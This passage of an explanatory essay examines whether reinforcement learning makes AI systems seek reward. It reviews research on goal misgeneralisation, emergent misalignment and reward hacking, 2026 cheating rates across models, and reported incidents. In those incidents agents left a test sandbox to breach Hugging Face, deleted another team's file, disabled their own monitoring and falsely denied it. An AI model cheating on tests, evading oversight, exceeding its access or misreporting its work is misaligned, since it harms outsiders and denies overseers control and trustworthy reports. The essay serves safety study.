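Suppose an agent in a simple video game can move left or right and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a coin. Its network has two inputs. One, *x*₁, is 1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The other, *x*₂, gives the same information about the wall at the end of the level. The network computes *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and uses the spam filter's formula to turn *z* into *p*, its probability of moving right. After each move to the right, the simplest kind of reinforcement learning changes each weight by

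η *r* (1 − *p*) *x*

where *r* is the reward that followed and η is the step size. The reward only sets the size of the correction. It is not one of the network's inputs, so the network need not represent it at all.

In every training level, the coin lies beside the wall on the right. If the weights on the coin and wall inputs start at zero and the step size is 0.1, one rewarded move adds 0.05 to each weight. The weights stay equal because the inputs always agree. When both reach 2, the agent moves right 98% of the time, and a tester cannot tell from its scores whether it is heading for the coin or the wall. If the tester then puts the coin on the left, the inputs cancel out and the agent moves at random.

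Now suppose the wall is easier to see, so its input is 3 instead of 1. The wall's weight grows three times as fast as the coin's, and training might end with weights of 0.4 for the coin and 1.2 for the wall. The agent still moves right 98% of the time in training, but when the coin is on the left, it runs to the wall 96% of the time.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier cases. In a game, an agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward. A medical program learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of detecting signs of pneumonia.

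Developers can rule out the wall as the agent's goal by moving the coin around during training, but only because somebody has thought of that possibility. Moving the coin does not rule out the more troublesome possibility that the agent aims to get a high score from whatever program awards it. This aim fits the training scores as well as the intended one does when the program scores correctly, and better when it makes a mistake.

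### Whether reward becomes the aim

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that many people worried about AI had confused what training does with what the trained system pursues. Textbooks describe a reinforcement learning agent as maximising reward, and these people had taken the description literally.

His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a bin. When the robot is rewarded, its network is processing information about trash and bins, so training strengthens the computations that find and move trash. Suppose the robot later works out that the button changes its weights. If it pressed the button itself, it would train itself to press buttons, and less trash would reach the bin. A robot that aims at tidy rooms therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as people who care about their families have a reason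 to avoid an addictive drug.

Turner also rejects the argument that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce systems that seek it. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but the animals it produced do not aim at it as such. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as tidy rooms. He accepts that AIXI would kill its users and take control of its reward, but doubts that any real system trained by reinforcement learning approaches AIXI as it improves. Theorems guarantee that some learning methods find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume far more exploration than a real robot could survive.

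Researchers who study AIXI accept that reward is not by definition a network's goal, but they argue that training on a wide range of tasks could lead a network to pursue it. A developer may train one language model to write programs, prove theorems and answer letters. These tasks have little in common except that something scores the results, so "get a high score" is a single aim that covers them all. Turner had mentioned this possibility, using mazes and sonnets as examples, but he thought that training on many tasks would strengthen other aims just as much.

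The same researchers add that a network that keeps its skills in new circumstances should also keep its goal. They ask why its abilities would survive a change of year if its goal did not. This argument is weaker. A false belief about arithmetic lowers reward whatever the network is trying to do, so training tends to correct it. But a goal that differs from reward only in situations that never arise in training does not lower reward there, and it need not make the network less skilled, since the agent that runs to the wall steers just as well as one that runs to the coin.

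A better objection to Turner is that a simple training rule can produce a complicated network. The rule in the coin game involves no planning, but it could train a large network that plans ahead, and such a network might plan to get reward. Turner's essay was mainly about simple training rules of this kind.

Language models have also weakened part of Turner's case. The robot in his example has no concept of reward early in training, so training cannot strengthen thoughts about reward. A language model, however, has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. Turner had not analysed such models in 2022, and he has since said that they make reward-seeking more likely than he had thought. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a system that mainly pursues its reward signal.

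### Testing whether a model follows its grader

The two views make the same predictions as long as the *grader*, the program that scores a model's work, rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, researchers need cases in which the model believes the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. Reading the model's written reasoning is not enough, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, and "to get a high score" may just be shorthand for doing the task well.

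Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained them further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy read that the grader prefers one of two equivalent ways to write a list in Python, while users prefer the other. The second copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

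gap = rate(grader prefers *f*, users prefer not-*f*) − rate(grader prefers not-*f*, users prefer *f*)

where each rate is the share of programs written in style *f*. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the users, and near zero if it ignores both. The documents have to mention both parties because a helpful model that read only about the grader might assume that users liked the same style.

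The team applied this method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

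In a further test, on honesty, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The figures show how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 trials.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
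|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. A model that followed its developers would have shown the opposite pattern.

This is the best evidence so far for the AIXI side. Turner defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. The late version mostly made that choice when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. However, the documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both early copies broke their promises much less often than the early version had before reading them. The result also resembles only half of the reward-seizure argument, because the model did what it thought would earn a reward but did not try to take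 control of the reward, and the test gave it no obvious way to do so. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pleases the grader for some further purpose, such as preventing changes to its weights.

They checked the method on three models that they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed which party each model had learned to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, also reports results for two models that Redwood Research, an AI-safety nonprofit, had trained to cheat on tests. This training raised the grader's gap from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and changed it far less in the other, which was a weaker cheat.

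The o3 result may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in design and training, so this failure does not refute the original finding, but it counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning on programming tasks makes a language model seek reward.

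An earlier Anthropic experiment came closer to testing reward seizure. Researchers trained a model on tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a chance to rewrite the program that calculated its reward. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. An agent like AIXI that understood the opportunity would have taken it almost every time.

### Narrow training with broad effects

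Training can also change a model's behaviour on topics that the training did not cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, about 20% of the time on a selected set. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*. It disappeared when they changed the requests to say that the flawed code was for a computer security class.

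At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, then asked every copy 44 questions, most of them on other topics. The copies trained on correct answers behaved normally, while those trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, slightly more so when the errors were subtle. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad advice about cars listed robbing a bank first.

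Wang and colleagues produced the same kind of effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer instead of an example to copy. Because a score carries very little information, they concluded that the model probably already had some representation of general misbehaviour, which training only had to strengthen.

The researchers used a second network to break the model's internal activity down into 2.1 million simpler features, then picked out the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in the misaligned copies. They strengthened and weakened these one at a time. Ten had an especially strong effect on misalignment, and the strongest was a feature they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Some of the models trained by reinforcement learning described themselves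 in their reasoning as having a "bad boy persona".

This suggests why narrow training has such broad effects. The text that models learn from contains many malicious characters who would give bad advice on any subject, including cars. Making the model more like such a character improves its score on all 6,000 examples, whereas giving bad advice only about cars would be a new and unusually specific habit to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, changed the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. They found no strong example of this. They also describe the misalignment as broad but uneven, since some questions provoke it far more than others.

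*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar figures for models trained on harmful examples about medicine, finance or sport. Each model gave 1,344 answers to questions outside its field, of which 26.8% were misaligned for the medicine model, 34.5% for the finance model and 27.3% for the sport model.

The finding shows how training can produce an aim that nobody chose and that the training task does not mention. This does not look like reward seizure, because the models were not trying to control a score, and most graders would give a villainous answer about bank robbery a low score. The effect can be easy to undo. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to suppress it completely in the model trained on flawed code. When they trained models on ordinary human writing instead of synthetic wrong answers, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become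 slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with.

### Learning to cheat

Developers do not normally train models on deliberately bad advice, but they sometimes reward cheating by accident. *Reward hacking* is unintended behaviour that earns a high reward. In a well-known example from a boat-racing game, the AI circled endlessly to collect bonus points and never finished the race. Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that this AI was not seeking reward in the sense that Turner disputes, because it had no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without reward hacking. It may notice that it could cheat on a test, reason that the grader would probably catch it, and do the work honestly for the sake of the score.

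An Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks could become misaligned much more broadly. The model reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, tried to sabotage safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently repeated the central experiment on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct programs would fail, and gave the model hints about how to cheat.

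They then measured misalignment as the average of ten scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight scores came from conversations in which another AI probed for bad behaviour. The other two came from staged situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and in the other it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to. Five runs in an environment without the loopholes served as a further control.

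In some runs, the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this case. Those models cheated too, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never cheated. This is hard to explain if a model simply learns to pursue reward, since the rewarded behaviour was the same with either prompt. It fits Turner's account better, because training seems to have strengthened the model's interpretation of the cheating at the time. Changing the prompt may not be a reliable remedy, however, since Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit in a similar experiment on other models.

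Jose and Stastny also tried to change the meaning of cheating before Llama learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Its responses then endorsed reward hacking, even in a debate. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models that had not been trained on the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the other models' five runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five puts the four highest scores in the group of four, so this result would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.008).

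This failure is a reason for mild caution about the o3 experiment, which also relied on invented documents. A model may repeat a belief and act on it in some situations while older associations still determine how it responds to training. But Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour immediately after the documents, without further reinforcement learning, so the problem affects their result less directly.

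The effects are not always so wide. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real programming tasks, it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often but did not become broadly misaligned. Researchers still know little about which parts of training encourage such traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring these training pressures, which people have so far mostly debated qualitatively.

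### How often models cheated in 2026

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the scenarios use 11 software environments and that each variant runs five times. The differences between models were enormous:

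| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Two models from the same company cheat at very different rates, so reinforcement learning evidently does not have to produce frequent cheating. But a low rate does not prove that a model has the intended aim, because a model that expects graders to catch cheating, as in Meinke's example, would also cheat rarely. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between its grader and its user as a test, and chose the user's style for that reason.

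Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers quite different kinds of behavior. An agent that tampers with the scoring program is doing something close to what Cohen and colleagues predict. Another agent that Gray Swan counted as cheating was asked to free space in shared file storage and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. That looks more like carelessness, or too much determination to finish the job.

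Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five models it examined in hacking tests. It counted as cheating any breach of the test's rules or action beyond the task, such as searching online for existing solutions. 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026) gives the institute's figures, based on 475 runs per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest cheating rate, 14.1%, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview the lowest, 7.8%. When researchers asked about the cheating, the models' answers did not always acknowledge it.

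AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intention to deceive, and one of its cases supports this caution. A configuration mistake made a task impossible to complete as intended, but the model kept looking for a solution and eventually contacted services outside the institute's systems. This set off a security alarm but did no damage. The model may have been seeking a high score, but ordinary persistence explains the behaviour just as well.

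### Incidents outside the laboratory

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Outsiders cannot calculate a rate from this number, because the total work the agents did is not public.

An incident in July most closely resembles the reward-seizure prediction. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI agents left a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to a test of their cybersecurity skills. They tried to get a good result without doing the task, and they harmed an outsider in the process. But the report gives no sign that they tried to secure their scores for the long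 term or to stop people from intervening, the behavior that makes the imagined agent with the camera so dangerous.

The agent's goal is less clear in other cases. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". However serious the breach was, it is not by itself evidence of reward-seeking.

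On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The published facts are consistent with an agent that had the goal of escaping oversight, but also with one that misread its instructions and then gave a bad account of its work.

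In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. The low risk is therefore not evidence against Cohen and colleagues' argument, which implies that weak agents would cause little trouble. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

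## Comparing the probability of unfriendly AI from each kind of research

METR judged the capabilities of Anthropic's models separately from their aims, and a comparison of research streams has to keep the same two things apart. Let *f* be the probability that a stream produces the first AGI, and *u* the probability that an AGI from that stream would be unfriendly. Then

P(uFAI from the stream) = *f* × *u*

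Because the formula counts only the first AGI, the streams don't overlap, and their shares add up to the total probability that the first AGI is unfriendly. The formula leaves out the possibility that a harmful AGI follows a harmless one. Anyone who uses it also has to decide which stream a hybrid belongs to, such as a language model joined to an AIXI-like planner.

The product is a stream's total risk, which a government would want to know when choosing which field to watch. Dividing it by the amount of work gives the risk per researcher-year, which the LessWrong commenters were really arguing about in 2012. A graduate student can't use either number to work out the effect of one more paper, because a paper can change *f* or *u* for several streams at once.

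### What the researcher-years counted

In *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, lincolnquirk imagined investors putting $450 million into AGI projects over ten years. He assumed a third would pay for basic capabilities research and estimated that this would buy about 1,500 researcher-years at $100,000 each. A commenter replied that people had probably already spent about 150,000 researcher-years on AI, and that some 10,000 researchers were adding at least 10,000 more every year. The commenter accepted that private projects might be more promising, or more threatening, than academic ones, but found it implausible that they were a hundred times more so.

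These figures are not directly comparable, because the 1,500 is a guess about one future decade and the 150,000 is a running total for all of AI, including robotics, logic and AGI research itself. At the commenter's rate, the field would do at least 100,000 researcher-years of work in that same decade, which makes the ratio about 67 instead of 100. Both numbers are so rough that this correction hardly matters.

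Suppose each stream carried a total risk of 10%. The risk per researcher-year would then be about 1 in 15,000 in the small stream and about 1 in 1.5 million in the large one, making it 100 times higher in the small stream. If a year of work were instead equally dangerous in both, and the large stream carried a total risk of 10%, the small stream would carry only 0.1%. The commenter who found the forecast unalarming was assuming something closer to equal risk per researcher-year, which the reply about P(uFAI) contradicts.

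However, the 1,500 researcher-years in the reply belong to projects whose *aim* is AGI, while its supporting example, AIXI, is a body of *theory*. DeepMind's work is AGI research if classified by its aim, but machine learning if classified by its theory. This distinction mattered to forecasts even then. GiveWell (2011) recorded a conversation in which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, doubted that mainstream companies doing AI research would produce AGI, with the possible exception of Google. He thought neuroscientists and AGI startups were more likely to do so.

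If we classify research by its aim, AGI research now looks far more dangerous per year than ordinary machine learning, because companies that set out to build AGI developed many of the leading language models. The same work counts toward the risk from machine learning if we classify it by technique. lincolnquirk's fear of well-funded AGI companies has therefore held up much better than the argument about AIXI.

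### When the ranking flips

The rest of this comparison groups research by technique, as the 2012 argument did when it contrasted machine learning with AGI theory, and keeps the figures of 1,500 and 150,000. A few dozen theorists working for 25 years would total about a thousand researcher-years, so 1,500 is close enough for AGI theory too. The percentages below are illustrations, not estimates.

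| Assumption | AGI theory (*f* × *u*) | Machine learning (*f* × *u*) | Larger total risk | Larger risk per researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI theory is the likelier route | 20% × 90% = 18% | 5% × 20% = 1% | AGI theory, 18 times | AGI theory, 1,800 times |
| Machine learning is the likelier route | 1% × 90% = 0.9% | 70% × 20% = 14% | Machine learning, 16 times | AGI theory, 6 times |
| AGI theory has almost no chance | 0.1% × 90% = 0.09% | 70% × 20% = 14% | Machine learning, 156 times | Machine learning, 1.6 times |
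| Explicit theory makes an AGI safer | 1% × 10% = 0.1% | 70% × 50% = 35% | Machine learning, 350 times | Machine learning, 3.5 times |

Machine learning carries the larger total risk if the ratio of its *f* to AGI theory's is greater than the ratio of AGI theory's *u* to its own. If *u* is 90% for AGI theory and 20% for machine learning, then machine learning has to be more than 4.5 times as likely as AGI theory to arrive first. Its risk is spread over a hundred times as much work, so it would have to be more than 450 times as likely to carry the larger risk per researcher-year as well.

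Machine learning now looks like the much more likely route, so the first row is very hard to defend. Someone who accepts the second row's values of *f* can rank AGI theory as the greater total danger only by putting *u* for machine learning below about 1.3%. Testers have measured misbehaviour in trained systems, which makes confidence in such a low value difficult to justify, though it doesn't establish a value for *u*.

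The ranking per researcher-year is much less certain, because it depends on whether AGI theory's chance of reaching AGI first is closer to one in a hundred or one in a thousand, which nobody can measure. Machine learning has also grown a great deal since 2012, and growth alone can make a field look safer by spreading the same total risk over more researcher-years.

### The effect of one more paper

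A research stream's average risk is a poor guide to the risk from individual pieces of work. Cohen and colleagues, for example, argue that an advanced agent would seize its reward. Their paper belongs to AGI theory, so the average assigns it a share of that stream's risk. But the paper contains no practical method for building such an agent, and reading it may dissuade somebody from trying to build one.

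A paper can change total risk by moving probability from one route to another. Using the numbers in the second row of the table, and assuming the overall probability of AGI stays the same, moving one percentage point of *f* from machine learning to AGI theory adds 0.9 points of risk from AGI theory and removes 0.2 from machine learning, for a net increase of 0.7. Moving the point the other way lowers the total by the same amount. A capabilities paper could therefore reduce the danger in principle, by making the safer route more likely to produce AGI first, but in practice it would probably also make AGI arrive sooner and leave less time for safety work.

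Safety research changes *u* instead. Lowering *u* for machine learning from 20% to 19% would reduce total risk by 0.7 percentage points, since *f* is 70%. The same improvement for AGI theory, where *f* is 1%, would reduce it by 0.01 points. No single paper has effects this large, but the 70-to-1 ratio would hold for smaller improvements too. This comparison assumes that a theoretical result helps only with theoretical agents, which is often false. For instance, the problem of the agent and the camera could also arise in a trained system.

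### Whether explicit theory makes a safer AGI

Most of the rows above give a higher *u* for AGI theory because they are estimates for something like AIXI. But many people at MIRI thought that a system designed from explicit theory, with safety as a requirement from the start, would be much safer than one that emerged from training.

The participants in the 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, whose transcript Open Philanthropy hosts, argued about this. Luke Muehlhauser guessed that the easiest route to AGI was a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow AI. He thought such a system would have a very different architecture from one whose builders had thought about safety from the beginning. He compared the second kind to autopilot software, whose engineers want guarantees about what it will do and accept more design work to get them. If he was right, the stream with the highest *f*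 also has a high *u*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was more willing to accept opaque components in the parts of an AI that produce beliefs than in the parts that choose actions. If a separate checker can verify a proof, for example, any process can generate it, so long as that process cannot break out and attack the rest of the system. He was also fairly comfortable with a vision module that had learned from data by a well-understood algorithm. He was nervous about procedures that try out many policies and keep whichever worked best, especially if those policies could alter the AI's own code. By this standard AlphaFold would be acceptable, because it only predicts. An AI agent trained with rewards to act on a computer is much closer to what worried him.

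Dario Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because nobody understood how its perception module worked. He thought a capable AI could come to understand the module and its limitations. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, thought developers could add safety later, but the later they added it, the more technical work they would need to have done beforehand. Yudkowsky accepted that somebody might reuse individual parts of an unsafe system, but he was much more pessimistic about making the whole system safe after it was built.

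They also disagreed about testing. Steinhardt thought that a system which blindly repeated whatever had worked before would not work very well. He also doubted that a procedure that had made 10,000 good suggestions would suddenly make a disastrous one. Yudkowsky answered that the problem is a change of context. A designer who tests a policy 10,000 times in simulation and then once in the real world has run only one real-world test. He accepted that if a system has passed 1,000 trials, and the next trial is an independent draw from the same source, the chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000. (If every failure rate is assumed equally likely at the start, the chance is 1 in 1,002.) But he argued that an AI's first use of much greater abilities would not be such a draw. Tests have since become far more elaborate, but the objection still applies to any ability or opportunity that a model did not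 have during testing.

The best reply to the case for explicit theory is that a known goal can still be bad. AIXI's goal is as explicit as any agent's, yet Cohen and colleagues' argument still applies to it. Conversely, a trained network could have acceptable goals that nobody can confirm.

Explicitness does let people find faults before they build anything, but this lowers *u* only if the builders take the time to look for faults and are willing to abandon a design that has them. The advantage may also shrink when a theory is turned into a working program. Veness and colleagues had to replace AIXI's mixture of programs with a learned model before it could play Pac-Man, and a version that could handle real images would need a far larger learned model. That model could be as hard to interpret as any neural network, even though the planner would be explicit. Meanwhile, developers can make trained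 systems somewhat less opaque, as OpenAI's researchers did when they found and weakened a "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o.

Haste can raise *u* for any design. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each want to build the first AI and can work faster by skimping on precautions. A small example of the same kind shows why *f* and *u* are not independent. Suppose two careful teams each have a 50% chance of finishing first, with a *u* of 10%. If one team cuts corners while its rival stays careful, its *f* rises to 70% and its *u* to 30%. Its chance of winning with a safe AGI rises from 45% to 49%, so it has an incentive to cut corners. But if both teams do so, each again has a 50% chance of finishing first, and the total risk rises from 10% to 30%.

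### What the surveys estimate

Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents to assume that a machine able to do most human jobs would exist at some point, then to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity in the long run. The worst was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The averages differed a great deal between groups:

| Group | Response rate | Extremely good | Existential catastrophe |
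|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in AGI conferences | 65% | 28% | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 17% | 18% |
| Most cited authors in AI | 29% | 20% | 8% |
| Greek AI association | 10% | 31% | 6% |
| All | 31% | 24% | 18% |

Every group answered the same question, about a machine that anybody might build by any method, so these figures do not measure a 24% risk from AGI research and an 8% risk from mainstream AI. An AGI researcher who feared Google's neural networks and one who feared AIXI could both have answered 24%. The question also told people to assume that the machine would exist, which removes *f*. The answers are therefore closer to an average of *u* over all the routes that a respondent had in mind, though they also include catastrophes that people cause with an obedient AI.

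Part of the gap between the groups probably comes from different expectations about how capable the machines would become. The median AGI participant gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of reaching the human level, while the median most-cited author gave 50%. Assuming that only such machines could cause a catastrophe, dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by these figures gives the probability of catastrophe if such machines are built, about 27% and 16%. This reduces the gap from threefold to less than twofold, though the calculation is crude because it mixes means with medians.

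Müller and Bostrom describe the two conference groups as "theoretical" and the other two as "technical". The first label is strange for the AGI participants, since the paper reports that the vast majority of them do technical work. Selection may explain more of the difference between the groups than theory does, because people who think AGI is possible and very important are more likely to attend a conference about it. The Greek figure is based on only 26 replies.

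Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches that respondents thought would contribute most and their later predictions. If respondents had believed that one route was much more dangerous than another, such a correlation might have appeared. Its absence is only weak evidence that they did not believe this, because there were 170 replies and respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked.

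A much larger survey found similar results among mainstream researchers. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Asked a question of almost the same form, respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9% and a median of 5%. The mean is close to the 8% that the most-cited authors gave a decade earlier.

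They also asked different random groups of respondents more directly about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean probability was 16.2% (median 5%) for such an outcome from AI advances in general, and 19.4% (median 10%) for one resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. The 19.4% is the survey's closest figure to P(uFAI), with all streams combined. But loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it should be no more likely than the general case. Naming the cause seems to have raised the estimate.

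Who answers the question affects the estimates even more. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, although the journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, found that most groups responded at similar rates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event about these risks gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on a version of the question behind the 16.2% figure. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled machine learning experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Low estimates might therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the arguments, though high ones might equally come from people who studied the arguments because they were already worried.

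A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, divides the risk by how far AI has progressed by 2030. In May and June 2026, a panel of experts estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The forecasters did not separate an AI with bad goals from one that people misuse.

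Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 types of risk. They estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. This category includes misuse and accidents as well as misaligned goals. The estimate is far higher than the panel's forecast, but its threshold for harm was far lower, since either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses would qualify.

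Other surveys cover policy. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% of researchers said slower global progress would make them most optimistic, and 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions differ too much to measure the change exactly, and neither covers which kind of research people would slow first. Few survey designers would think to ask that, now that nearly all the plausible candidates for AGI use machine learning.

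### How safety research followed these judgements

In 2015 MIRI opened an online forum for technical research on the foundations of intelligent agents. Its guidelines listed recent advances in AI and machine learning as off topic. This appalled one critic, who thought that real AGIs would contain nothing resembling Solomonoff induction, that time spent on AIXI was probably wasted, and that a purely theoretical programme would be useless until it was nearly complete. He expected the first AGI in 10 to 15 years and wanted MIRI to study practical systems, including ways to confine and test an untrusted AI.

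A defender of the forum explained that the rule was narrower than it looked. It excluded news of the latest deep learning benchmark scores, but not posts on whether deep learning could learn human values. The plan was to design a safe AI that used Solomonoff induction, then ask whether practical algorithms predicted well enough to replace it. That order is reasonable if the substitution is easy, but the tests in which language models fell further and further behind a simple digit counter suggest that it might not be.

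MIRI added a machine learning agenda the following year. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues cite recent progress in describing images, playing Atari games and beating a champion at Go. They list eight research topics for systems that use methods like those of 2016 but may be much more capable. MIRI's earlier agenda had focused on how to design highly reliable agents in general. The new paper describes that work as still valuable, so MIRI was pursuing both as a hedge.

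Several of the eight topics also arise with AIXI. One is how to give a system goals about the world rather than its own sensory data, the problem of the camera and the sheet of paper. Another is "mild optimization", getting a system to stop once it has achieved a goal well enough. Others include limiting side effects and removing a system's incentives to deceive its operators or compete with them for resources.

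The topic closest to everyday machine learning is how a system can notice that its training data fit more than one hypothesis. Taylor and colleagues repeat a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a program to identify bugs on microscope slides. The program was remarkably accurate because it could use the size of the bubbles in the slides, which differed between types of bug because people had prepared each type's slides on a different day. A better program would keep both hypotheses, that the labels depend on the bugs or on the bubbles, and ask a person to label a slide on which the two disagree. One existing method outputs a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time. It would still miss about 50 times in 1,000 decisions, whereas Taylor and colleagues wanted systems that eventually make no significant mistakes.

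The value of such work depends on *f*, as Jeff Kaufman observed in *Technical Distance to AGI* (2017). After talking to several machine learning researchers, he guessed that most of them would call safety research on current systems very important if those systems had a 10% chance of leading to AGI within ten years. If the chance was below 1%, he thought they would find the research interesting and useful but not a priority for somebody trying to do the most good. The value falls in proportion to *f*, with no cut-off between those figures. If *f* is a tenth as large, the same reduction in *u* is worth a tenth as much, which could still be a great deal if few people are working on the problem.

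Andrew Critch, who helped to write MIRI's 2016 agenda, took neglect into account explicitly when he rated research areas in 2020. His scores, which he calls entirely subjective, are out of ten:

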